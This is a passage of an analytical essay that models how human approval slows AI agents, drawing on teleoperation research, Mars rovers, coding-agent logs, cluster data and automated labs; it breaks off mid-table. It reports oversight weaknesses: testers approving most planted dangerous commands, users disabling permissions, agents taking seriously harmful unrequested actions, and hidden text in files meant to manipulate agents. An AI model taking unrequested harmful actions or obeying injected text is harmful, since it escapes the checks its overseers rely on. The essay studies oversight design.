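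Robotics researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many robots a person can operate, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can go without attention. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* found the older fan-out models overly optimistic and attributed this to variables such as neglect time, which mix what the robot can do with how the person behaves. So the 2,160 experiments are best read as an upper limit that no real person would reach.

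Well before that ceiling, requests begin to collide. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies a standard queueing formula to requests that arrive at random. For a single person it reduces to

average wait = (λ/μ)/(μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the person can handle per hour. Someone who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. If 15 arrive, the average wait is two minutes. At 27 an hour it is 18 minutes, and at 29 it is 58 minutes.

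The formula overestimates the wait for a small group of systems, because an AI that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. With ten serial systems, at most nine requests can be ahead of a new one, so the queue adds no more than about 18 minutes while the person is at work.

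## Earlier tests of the same idea in remote control

In the 1960s, engineers who wanted to operate machines on the Moon from Earth had to work out how a delay would affect the work. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) puts the round trip for a signal sent through a relay satellite at five to six seconds. An operator who closed a mechanical hand on a rock would wait that long to find out whether the hand had gripped it.

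In remote control, a person chooses each step and a radio link carries the command, so the roles are the reverse of those in a human relay. But the timing works the same way, because whoever chooses the next step has to wait for the result of the last one.

### Moving and waiting

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the first study of the problem in 1963. Their operators used a simple remote arm to grasp a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Some people had expected a delay to make such work impossible, but the operators managed it. They made a move, stopped until they could see what it had done, and then made the next one. Sheridan and Ferrell called this "move and wait", and predicted the time a task would take from a short formula:

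t = t₀ + (tᵣ + t_d)N

Here t is the time the task takes with the delay, and t₀ is the time without it. The delay is t_d, and tᵣ is the operator's reaction time, taken to be 0.2 seconds. N is the number of times the operator has to stop and wait. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, a task that needs five waits and would take 10 seconds without the delay takes 10 + 5 × (3.2 + 0.2) = 27 seconds.

This is the relay formula in different symbols, with t₀ in place of nc and tᵣ + t_d in place of r. The two totals are the same if the operator waits once per step. An operator who can safely make three moves without looking waits only once for all three, so N can be smaller than the number of moves.

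Ferrell continued this work in his doctoral thesis and a 1965 paper. According to Black, he could predict how long a task would take with a delay from the length of the delay and the time and number of separate moves the task needed without one. He also found that the number of waits rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the margin for error at the end, so each halving of the margin added the same number of waits.

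Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grip. Black, a student of Sheridan's, repeated the test with an arm that moved and turned as freely as a human arm. To create the delay, he ran a video tape through two recorders, so that the second played back what the first had recorded 3.5 seconds earlier. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier version and a harder one with smaller blocks or tighter holes. Every student did each version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials.

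Nobody told the students how to cope with the delay, but they all alternated between moving and waiting. Black plotted the average time for each task, and for each part of it, against the average number of waits, and the points fell close to a straight line. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, which is consistent with the delay plus the operator's reaction time.

The delay did the most harm where the work had to be precise. Carrying an object across the table took a few large moves, but lining it up at the end took many small ones, each followed by a wait. With the delay, the students took significantly longer to position the plate over the peg when the hole was tighter, whereas the size of the hole made no clear difference without the delay.

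The students also had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time while they waited, and their hands drifted, which the formula doesn't account for. Even breathing could spoil a careful alignment. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in place during the wait.

### The same delay on a fast and a slow machine

With the delay, Black's tasks took about ten times as long. He noted that the factor of ten was a coincidence and would have changed with a different delay. An experiment at MIT three years earlier shows how much the factor also depends on the machine.

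In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), McCandlish and two other operators moved a block into a slot on a computer screen. They controlled a pair of simulated fingers that travelled at less than half an inch per second and responded sluggishly while holding the block. Each operator completed ten runs at each of four delays. The table gives the average across the three operators.

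| Delay | Average time | Slowdown | Seconds added per second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 seconds | 1 | – |
| 3.2 seconds | 122 seconds | 1.4 | 11.7 |
| 8.0 seconds | 180 seconds | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| 12.8 seconds | 259 seconds | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The last column gives a rough value for N. According to the formula, N should be the same at every delay, and it nearly is, at about twelve waits per task. It rises at the longest delay, perhaps because two of the three operators issued more commands as the delay grew. In *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time*, Hoffmann and Drury (2019) discuss a more recent experiment, on a complex tracking task, in which the time also rose in a straight line with the delay.

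A delay of about three seconds made one task ten times as long and the other only 1.4 times as long. Black's arm followed the operator's hand almost at once, so his students spent most of a delayed trial waiting. The fingers on McCandlish's device moved slowly, so each wait was added to several seconds of movement that the operator would have needed anyway. The relay formula predicts this difference between short and long cycles, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and equipment, and each had only three operators.

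The formula doesn't hold for very short delays, because people don't stop for them. Korte, Nair and colleagues tested delays of up to 2.5 seconds in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (2014). Their interest was remote surgery, but they had people steer a general-purpose robot arm along a set path. They put the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people began to move and pause, which took longer but kept the arm on its path. When the experimenters set a pace that left no time for pausing, accuracy tended to get much worse beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people couldn't finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

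*Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020) also reported that people soon found ways to work with a robot that moved slowly, but not with one that started late. Participants guided a robot arm by moving their own. In some trials the robot started up to three quarters of a second late. In others it started promptly but moved slowly enough to fall behind by about as much. The relay formula counts a second of step duration the same as a second of relay latency in the total time. That seems reasonable for an AI that does nothing until the answer arrives, but it would be wrong for a task that needs continuous steering.

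### Supervisory control

One way for an operator to save time when the delay is longer is to wait less often, by predicting what the camera will show. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* describes displays that draw the arm's predicted position over the delayed picture, so that the operator can move the arm further before stopping to wait. An AI waiting for a person could similarly plan ahead from the result it expects, but it would lose that work whenever the result was different.

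The other way is to let the remote machine make some of the decisions. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) discusses machines that would have to do complicated work "on the moon and beyond" on command from Earth. Under supervisory control, a person gives the machine a goal instead of a series of movements. A computer beside the machine works out the movements, using its own sensors, and reports back. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) compares this to managing a subordinate. The person plans the work, teaches the machine to do it, monitors it, corrects it when necessary, and otherwise trusts it to carry on.

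Supervisory control reduces N in the formula. If a task needs twelve waits and the operator can hand it over in three pieces, three waits remain. At McCandlish's longest delay, that would cut the waiting from about 154 seconds to about 38.

McCandlish tested almost exactly this idea with three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to find the slot, and one to lower the block and release it. Two operators used them with the 12.8-second delay. Both issued about a third fewer commands than when they worked by hand and said the task was much easier, but neither clearly saved time. One averaged 207 seconds with the routines and 210 without them in his later set of runs. The other took 286 seconds with the routines and 230 without.

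McCandlish had expected the routines to remove the waits, but the operators still waited to see whether each one had worked. The routines were also slow, making the task roughly 50% longer even with no delay. Delegation saves time only if the machine works at a reasonable speed and the person is willing to stop checking every stage.

Later systems did better. Brooks and Sheridan tested a supervisory system on jobs such as fetching tools, removing nuts and turning valves, with no signal delay. They concluded that it could improve on every form of manual control except the best one, in which the operator's hand moves the arm directly and feels the forces on it. A local computer can also react sooner than a distant person, for example to stop a collision, as Sheridan points out, or to tighten the arm's grip on a slipping object.

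The equivalent for an AI that investigates a question is to let it take the quick steps itself, while a person sets the goals and handles the steps that could do harm. Karnofsky's tool AI, with its list of queries approved in advance, was already a modest version of this. This arrangement would save the most time in long runs of small corrections that each depend on the last, which is where Black's students lost the most.

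### How many robots one person can serve

A machine that can work alone for a while leaves its supervisor free to attend to another. To work out fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, Olsen and Goodrich start from what happens when the person looks away. A simple robot might accept a compass direction and drive until it meets a rock. Its neglect time ends when it stops making acceptable progress, and interaction time is how long the person then takes to understand the situation and give a new instruction. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because much of it is thinking.) The formula is

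fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

If the robot drives for 90 seconds on average and the person needs 30 seconds to redirect it, fan-out is 120/30, or four robots. Fan-out would rise to seven if software that steered around rocks doubled the neglect time to 180 seconds, or if a better control screen halved the interaction time to 15 seconds. The earlier limit for AI systems, 1 + c/h, has the same form.

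Olsen and Goodrich point out that communication delay resembles neglect, since in both cases the robot has to operate for a while without instructions. Engineers who designed robots for distant places had therefore already worked on robots that could run without an operator's constant attention.

But a high fan-out can be misleading. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next rock, which increases its neglect time and therefore its fan-out, even though it gets less done. The share of steps kept has the same weakness. An AI that thinks for an hour between searches keeps nearly all its steps under a human relay, but only because it takes so few.

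Interaction time is also hard to observe, because nobody can see when a person is thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person keeps going, and calculate interaction effort from those two figures. This effort is unlikely to stay fixed as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing and can keep only a few such things in mind. Someone relaying for ten AI systems would presumably also need longer per request than someone relaying for one.

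The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the waits that occur when the person doesn't. Slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, describe three kinds of wait in the model. A vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem, which is the interaction time again. It may first wait in a queue while the operator deals with other vehicles. It also waits when the operator is free but hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell call a wait for situation awareness.

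A simple way to allow for the last two is to add them to the interaction time, as if a vehicle that nobody has noticed were already taking up the operator's attention:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waits)

In the example, an average wait of 15 seconds reduces fan-out from four robots to three, since 1 + 90/45 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell found that failing to notice that a vehicle needs attention can matter even when the queue should be short. In a highly automated system where operators step in only for exceptions, waits for situation awareness reduced the number of vehicles an operator could handle by 36%, compared with a model that left waits out. A similar loss seems likely for human relays, because the time a person takes to notice a request is the most variable part of relay latency. Automating routine requests would shorten the queue, but the person might then pay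 less attention and take longer to notice the remaining requests.

### Rovers on Mars

The delay to Mars is far longer than the delay to the Moon. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions, so nobody can steer a rover by watching its camera. The command schedule is a bigger limit than the signal delay. Controllers usually send instructions about once per Martian day, which lasts 24 hours and 39 minutes, because they need time to study the latest pictures and write the next plan, and because the rover does most of its driving in daylight.

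McCandlish's task took a minute and a half without a delay and needed about twelve waits with one. With Mars at its farthest, twelve round trips of 44 minutes would add almost nine hours. With one set of instructions a day, they would take twelve days. Most of the relay latency therefore comes from the working routine on Earth. Office hours can similarly delay a three-day experiment by far more than the time it takes to read the result.

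NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers therefore make some decisions themselves. Their navigation software can examine the ground ahead and steer around rocks that controllers couldn't see when they wrote the plan. If a route had five such rocks, one behind another, a rover that stopped at each to ask for help would lose five days, while one that steered around them itself might lose a few minutes at each.

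Both rovers can also choose some of their own targets for a laser that analyses rock from a distance. At the end of a drive, a rover is among rocks that nobody on Earth has looked at closely. It can pick a promising rock and measure it the same day, instead of sending pictures home and waiting for the next plan before aiming at a particular one. In both cases the onboard computer makes a small decision that would otherwise add a day's delay, and the scientists still decide where the rover should go and what it should look for.

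### Where a signal differs from a person

A radio link adds about the same delay to every message and delivers it unchanged. A person relaying steps can take anywhere from seconds to days, and can also refuse a step, improve it, misreport its result or forget it.

The ability to refuse can save time as well as prevent harm. In the earlier example, the person who comes and goes added only about 1.1% to the time of each 72-hour experiment. If that person spots a fatal flaw in more than about one proposal in ninety before the experiment starts, the relay saves more time than it adds. Checking 10-second searches can't save time, because a person who takes 84 seconds to check a search takes longer than the AI would need to run it and discard the result.

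If a person overlooks one request in a hundred until the next day, the average relay latency rises by about 14 minutes. Communication software can resend a lost message automatically after a set time. With a human relay, forgotten requests can be resent this way only if the AI or a second person tracks which requests are still open.

A mistake in a person's report to an AI can do more harm than a delay. Black's students saw exactly what the camera recorded, 3.5 seconds late. An AI that depends on a person may instead receive a summary, and if the summary leaves out an error message or an odd reading, the AI may base its next step on a false idea of what happened. After a three-day experiment, a careless sentence in the report could waste another three days.

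## Steps of seconds: web searches, commands and proof checks

Most of a coding agent's steps finish before a person could read the request. In the larger collection of logs at SyFI TraceLab, Claude Code took a median of 27 milliseconds to read a file, 75 milliseconds to edit one and 329 milliseconds to run a shell command. Across Claude Code and Codex together, 61.3% of tool calls finished in under a second and another 25.4% in under ten seconds.

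At this scale, the length of a step has little effect on how much a relay slows the cycle, because model time takes up nearly all of it. A person who adds 84 seconds, the median wait in the coding logs, makes the cycle 18 times as long for a file read and 17 times as long for a shell command, although the command itself takes twelve times as long to run as the file read.

Web lookups are slower, averaging about 16 seconds per call at SyFI TraceLab, in a category that combines searches, page fetches and other remote tools. A typical search is probably much quicker, because a few slow calls can greatly raise an average. For example, calls that read or search files average 0.93 seconds, even though the median file read takes 27 milliseconds. Some of the timings run from the agent's request to the result, so they may also include time the user spent deciding whether to allow the call. But even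 if every lookup took 16 seconds, and the model needed its average of 11.5 seconds before each one, an 84-second relay would make the work take four times as long.

A proof check is also a command. It runs a program such as Lean on a formal proof and reports any line that doesn't follow. This takes a second or two for a short lemma and hours for a large library.

An AI that looks for a proof by trial and error has to make its attempts one at a time, because each attempt responds to the errors in the last one. Suppose a check takes two seconds and the model thinks for 30 seconds before each attempt. Two hundred attempts take 1.8 hours without a relay and 6.4 hours with a person who adds 84 seconds to each. The person contributes little, since the proof checker decides whether the proof is valid, and a check that runs in isolation can do almost no harm. If each attempt instead required an hour-long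 check of a whole library, the same person would slow the AI by only about 2%.

### Eighty searches for one report

Research agents make long series of web searches. Google's agent plans an inquiry, searches the web, reads what it finds, and repeats this until it can write a report. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, estimates about 80 searches for a typical query and up to about 160 for Max, a more thorough version. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60 minutes.

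Eighty searches in 20 minutes is one every 15 seconds, including all the reading and writing. The averages from the coding logs would give about 27 seconds per search, so Google's agent either searches faster or runs some searches at the same time.

Suppose the agent can only recommend searches, and a person types each query and pastes back the results. Forty-five seconds per search seems a fair guess for someone who works without a break. That allows a few seconds to read the query, about ten to switch windows and type it, and the rest to copy and paste the results. Over 80 searches, the relaying adds an hour, so the report takes 80 minutes instead of 20.

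The table compares this with other kinds of relay. The last two rows use the median and mean waits from the coding logs.

| Who handles the 80 searches | Time added per search | Time for the report | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | None | 20 minutes | 1 |
| A person who clicks to approve each one | 3 seconds | 24 minutes | 1.2 |
| A person who types and pastes without a break | 45 seconds | 80 minutes | 4 |
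| An attentive person with other things to do | 84 seconds | 2.2 hours | 6.6 |
| A person who comes and goes | 46.7 minutes | 63 hours | 188 |

These figures understate the relay's delay because they cover only the searches. Google's agent can also open and read web pages. If it had to read 40 pages for the report, and the person took 45 seconds to copy each one, the total would rise from 80 minutes to 110.

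The relay would also cost more than the research. Google estimates that a typical report costs one to three dollars in total. Paying most workers in a rich country to type for an hour would cost several times as much.

Grouping the queries helps some relays much more than others. If the agent could arrange its 80 searches in ten rounds of eight, the person who comes and goes would cause ten long waits instead of 80, and the report would take about nine hours instead of 63. The person who types without a break would still have to type all 80 queries, so the report would still take 80 minutes.

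A person relaying a search can usefully check only a few things. Google warns developers to be careful about letting the agent browse the web while it works with confidential files, because private information could leak out. Someone who reads each query before sending it could stop such a leak. Google also warns that files can contain hidden text designed to manipulate the agent, which a person copying and pasting in a hurry would probably pass along.

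### Questions that need only one search

Sometimes the relay delay doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know when a museum opens can type one search and read the answer. The relay takes 45 seconds, and the person may not need to take the result back to the AI.

The objection is fair for short tasks. The slowdown is a factor of four whether a task needs one search or eighty, but many people who wouldn't mind losing 45 seconds on one search would mind losing an hour on eighty. Finding out why a supplier raised its prices might take one search for the supplier's owner, another for the owner's accounts, and several more to follow up something in the accounts. Nobody could write the later queries without the earlier answers.

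In the coding logs, Zhu and colleagues counted, for each request, how many times the model resumed work after receiving a tool's result. Half of all requests needed this at most once, one in ten at least 20 times, and one in a hundred at least 86 times. If a person added 84 seconds each time, the total delay would be at most 84 seconds for half of the requests, at least 28 minutes for one in ten, and at least two hours for one in a hundred.

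The objection holds for the typical request but not for most of the agent's work. The average request needed 7.8 of these rounds, so the shorter half of requests accounted for at most about 6% of all rounds.

### Matched sessions at Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity offers Search, which finds information and writes an answer, and Computer, an agent that carries out a whole task. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions of the two that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds.

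According to Yang's article, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, the comparison used 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user had sent almost the same opening query to both products. This controls for differences between users and, to a large extent, between tasks, but it leaves out the many Computer queries that nobody had also tried in Search.

The 26 minutes and 33 seconds measure how much work the software does before it stops. The gap between them isn't the delay added by a human relay, because Search runs its own web searches and neither product had a person typing queries for it. After 33 seconds, Search has given its answer, and the user has to do whatever else the task requires. An agent could also take 26 minutes because it is slow.

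Yang and colleagues also estimate that the matched tasks would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a ratio of about 7.5. They took the actions that Computer had performed, set aside the searching and reading that Search could also do, and estimated, without timing anyone, how long an experienced person would need for the rest. The 36 minutes appears to be the 26 minutes of machine work plus an assumed ten minutes of human oversight. A language model's estimates of the human time gave similar results, and 25 interviews with active users suggested even larger savings.

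The 7.5 overstates relay latency in one way and understates it in another. It includes the time a person working from Search's answers spends deciding what to do next, whereas a relay only has to carry out the step. But it also assumes that the person works steadily until the task is finished, which leaves out the long absences found in the coding logs.

Yang also reports that Computer stays faster until human oversight reaches about four hours, 24 times the assumed ten minutes. Four hours is enough for about 170 waits of 84 seconds, or five of 46.7 minutes. Computer paused at least once for the user in 38% of its sessions, most often to ask for approval.

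The comparison also supports the objection about simple questions. Yang argues that an agent makes each step cheaper, but the user has to specify the task carefully at the start and check the result at the end. This extra work is worthwhile only if the task is long enough. A person using Search could match Computer's total cost by finishing all the manual steps in under 20 minutes. After adopting Computer, users also sent more Search queries per day than similar users who hadn't adopted it, which would make sense if they still preferred Search for quick questions.

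### When users stop approving every command

Claude Code users have been reducing their role as relays. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, but users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to see how people used this option.

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. A single 84-second wait would last almost twice as long. The 99.9th percentile of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. At the average pace in the TraceLab logs, 45 minutes is about 95 steps, and waiting 84 seconds for approval of each step would add more than two hours.

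Experienced Claude Code users required manual approval less often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. With this approach, the person delays the work only when they see a reason to interrupt, instead of at every step.

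A similar pattern appears in Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as the relay formula would suggest. Another is that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

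Interventions by the company's own staff also fell, from 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff could therefore step in less without getting worse results. Fewer interventions may not have caused the higher success rate, because the models and the product were also improving over those months.

Six months later, Anthropic replaced most of the approvals with a second program that examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but the high approval rate also suggests that many people had stopped reading them.

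To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful at work, since a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on.

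The three-second approval in the table of searches therefore looks less attractive than its slowdown of 1.2 suggests, because the person clicking may have stopped checking by the 51st query. Taking longer over each query would presumably catch more mistakes, but 30 seconds each would add 40 minutes to a 20-minute report.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Claude Code had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users had chosen their own settings, and flagged sessions are not typical.

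The evidence on output is weaker. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automatic check shipped about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). It published this comparison of its own to promote the feature and did not describe the method. The developers who adopted the check may already have been more productive, or had more work that suited an agent.

If the whole 25% came from removing the approvals, then the approvals had been taking up a fifth of the time behind each pull request, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. That factor of 1.25 is far smaller than the factor of 17 for a single relayed command. One reason is that many users had already switched off some of the approval requests. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or set Claude Code to run shell commands without asking. Another reason is that developers still had to decide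 what to build and review the results, which takes just as long when commands run faster.

Developers could also keep the relay only for steps that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of tool calls on the public API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person approved only those, at 84 seconds each, the relay would add an average of 0.7 seconds per step, or about 2% to the average coding cycle of 28.3 seconds. With the person who comes and goes, it would add 22 seconds per step, and the work would still take 1.8 times as long.

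## Steps of minutes and hours: computing jobs, model training and automated chemistry

Many computing jobs and automated chemical reactions take between a few minutes and a few hours. People often take about as long to answer a request, so at this scale the loss from a relay depends heavily on the person. An AI with a ten-minute cycle completes 88% as many steps with the attentive relay, who adds 84 seconds to each, as it would with no relay. With the person who comes and goes, who adds 46.7 minutes, it completes 18% as many.

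### Agents and people on one computing cluster

The closest evidence to a direct test comes from the Harvard computing cluster mentioned earlier. Zheng and colleagues collected its logs from 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. About a fifth of the users ran coding agents, which submitted more than half of the jobs.

The median loop from one job submission to the next took 16.3 minutes for agents and 30.1 minutes for people. The table shows how many loops each group had finished after different times. The last two columns give the share of loops still unfinished at one time that had finished by the next.

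| Time since submission | Agents finished | People finished | Agents, of those left | People, of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| 30 minutes | 65.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 78.8% | 66.4% | 39% | 33% |
| 3 hours | 91.3% | 88.8% | 59% | 67% |

The last two columns are a better guide than the "finished" columns, because both finished shares approach 100% and the gap between them would eventually close even if people stayed slower throughout. In each period up to an hour, agents finished a larger share of their remaining loops than people did. But of the loops that had already lasted an hour, people finished 67% within the next two hours and agents 59%. This fits the claim, since a delay of some minutes before a person returns to a job adds little to a loop of several hours.

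Loops shorter than an hour fit the formula less well. If people added a fixed delay, it would be 13.8 minutes, the difference between the two medians. Agents had finished 65.4% of their loops after 30 minutes, so people should have reached that share after about 44 minutes, but they took almost an hour. At both the median and the 65.4% mark, people needed about twice as long as agents, which fits working at half speed better than adding a fixed delay.

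One explanation is that people turn to other work when a job takes longer. Agents often poll the cluster's scheduler until a job finishes, whereas people tend to submit a job and come back later. If this explanation is right, relay latency grows with the length of the step, and a relay adds more time to half-hour jobs than a fixed delay would.

The gap after a cancelled job is closer to a pure human delay, because nobody has to wait for that job to finish. The median gap was 3.2 minutes for agents and 32.5 minutes for people, so agents were about ten times as fast. They were only about twice as fast over the full loop, which includes computing time.

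Agents and people did different work, so none of this proves the claim. About a third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9% of people's, so part of the agents' early lead may reflect shorter jobs rather than quicker reactions.

Agents were also less likely to waste a loop by repeating a failed job. When a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. A human relay wouldn't add this kind of waste, because the AI would still choose the next job and the person would only submit it.

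The agents weren't fully autonomous either. Zheng and colleagues counted a command as an agent's if the agent's software had started it, whether or not a user had approved it first. An agent that finished its work at midnight and waited until morning for instructions would also show a long loop. The 16.3 minutes therefore probably include some waiting for people, and a system that never waited would be faster.

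The study doesn't report how much of the agents' work fell at night or at weekends. For jobs of a few hours, that share may matter more than how quickly people react during the day, since an AI with two-hour steps can lose 70% of its steps just because people work only office hours.

### Five-minute training runs

AI researchers improve models partly by changing the training program, training a model, and checking whether it does better. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent runs this loop. The agent edits one file of a program that trains a small language model, then trains the model for exactly five minutes. It keeps the change if the model's score improves and discards it otherwise, then tries another.

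Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, expected the agent to run about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 while the user slept. He instructs users to disable all permissions when they start it, presumably so that it never pauses for approval.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one run the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Seven hundred five-minute experiments would take 58 hours one after another, so the two days may be rounded, or some experiments may have crashed early.

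With the attentive relay, each experiment would take 6.4 minutes, and 700 would take 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. With the person who comes and goes, the 700 would take 25 days. The person would have to start 35 experiments for each one that helped, with little to check in each, since a bad idea wastes only five minutes on one processor.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, also left the system running overnight on one of his company's models. Kahn reports that it ran 37 experiments and achieved a 19% improvement. If the run lasted eight hours, each experiment took about 13 minutes. A human relay who started the first experiment and then slept until morning would have had only one result by then.

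Other developers have ruled out such waits in their agents' instructions. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) uses a similar loop to develop AI models for clinicians. Its agent must complete a set number of experiments before it may pause to ask whether to continue. It must also kill any run that goes more than ten minutes over its time budget, which a person might otherwise have done.

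*AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that automates whole research projects, involves people at fewer points. Its designers argue that checking every step cancels the gains from automation, and that checking nothing lowers quality where a decision needs expertise. One mode pauses only three times: after the literature search, at the design of the experiments and at the final review. With the person who comes and goes, three pauses would add about 2.3 hours to a project, regardless of the number of training runs.

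### Training runs of hours and weeks

A human relay matters less when each training run takes hours. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that improve language models after their initial training. In one example, an agent set a program to watch its training log and wake it when a certain event appeared. Once woken, the agent compared the model's answers before training with those after 25 training steps. It then changed how the model generated its practice answers and stopped the job, which had been running for 2 hours and 40 minutes.

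The attentive relay would have lengthened this cycle by less than 1%, and the person who comes and goes would have lengthened it by 29%. That person would also have left the job running for another 46.7 minutes after the agent decided to stop it. The formula counts only lost time, but on expensive processors the wasted computing could matter just as much.

Training a leading company's largest model can take weeks. If each run takes six weeks and managers spend a day deciding whether to start it, the company can complete about 2% fewer runs. The same one-day delay before each five-minute experiment would cut the number of experiments from 288 a day to less than one.

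Shorter waits can still occur inside a long run. If a six-week run broke down ten times, and an agent had to wait 46.7 minutes for approval each time it restarted the run, the run would take just under 1% longer. That would barely slow the research, but thousands of processors would sit idle for nearly eight hours in total, which might be a good reason to let the agent restart the run without approval.

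Karpathy expects the leading AI labs to combine both scales. In the message that Kahn quotes, many agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, and people "(optionally) contribute on the edges". If people approve only the promotions, they are involved in the longest and most expensive runs, while the five-minute runs proceed without them. The relay formula supports the same division, but it doesn't measure whether an agent will promote the right ideas.

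### Chemistry at a minute per measurement

Some physical experiments are faster than Karpathy's training runs. RAISE is a robot that mixes liquids, places a droplet on a surface and measures the angle at which the two meet. It can take about one measurement a minute.

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected RAISE to an agent and asked it to find a mixture with a particular angle. The agent set up an optimisation program, which used the earlier results to choose most of the mixtures. A human operator approved the work in small increments. The campaign produced about 33 measurements in 2 hours and 38 minutes, or about one every five minutes instead of one a minute. The approvals explain only part of the difference, because the agent also had to write the program and repair it twice.

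One of those repairs shows that a person in the laboratory can find causes of failure that the agent doesn't know about. Two measurements failed because a lamp behind the droplet had moved slightly. The experimentalist found the cause but didn't tell the agent. The agent's program recorded each failure as an extremely bad result, which steered the search away from the most promising mixtures. The agent later noticed this error and restarted with the valid data.

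Removing the person would not have solved this, since the agent could not see the lamp. Möller and colleagues recommend giving agents access to sensor readings and the state of the equipment. Each measurement took only a minute, so the mistake was at least quick to correct.

### Reactions and measurements of half an hour

In flow chemistry, a pump pushes the ingredients through a narrow tube, and they react on the way. Pumping faster shortens the reaction. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) gives times of 5, 10 and 15 minutes for a reaction driven by light. The laboratory then measured the product by nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by how they respond in a magnetic field. This took 64 scans of 20 seconds each, or about 21 minutes, which is longer than any of the three reaction times.

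A ten-minute reaction and its measurement take about 31 minutes in total. An AI could complete 96% as many of these experiments with the attentive relay as it could alone, and 40% as many with the person who comes and goes.

Measuring samples that already exist can take just as long. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent partial control of an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. The agent had to find which of several chemicals best turned a starting material into a dye. A researcher approved the campaign once, including the samples the agent could use and the number of injections (each injection measures one sample). The agent then chose and submitted the injections itself, while the laboratory's software checked every request.

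At one point the researcher sent no message for 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 samples, about one every 39 minutes, and analysed 16 results. If every submission had needed approval from a person who was asleep, the instrument would have stopped after the first.

A person could also avoid the relay by queuing all 28 samples on the plate at the start. Running them all would take about 18 hours. An agent that chooses each sample based on the last result can skip some. When Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues replayed the recorded data in a simulation, the agent identified the best sample in every trial that allowed at least eight injections.

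| How the laboratory chooses samples | Injections | Total time |
|---|---|---|
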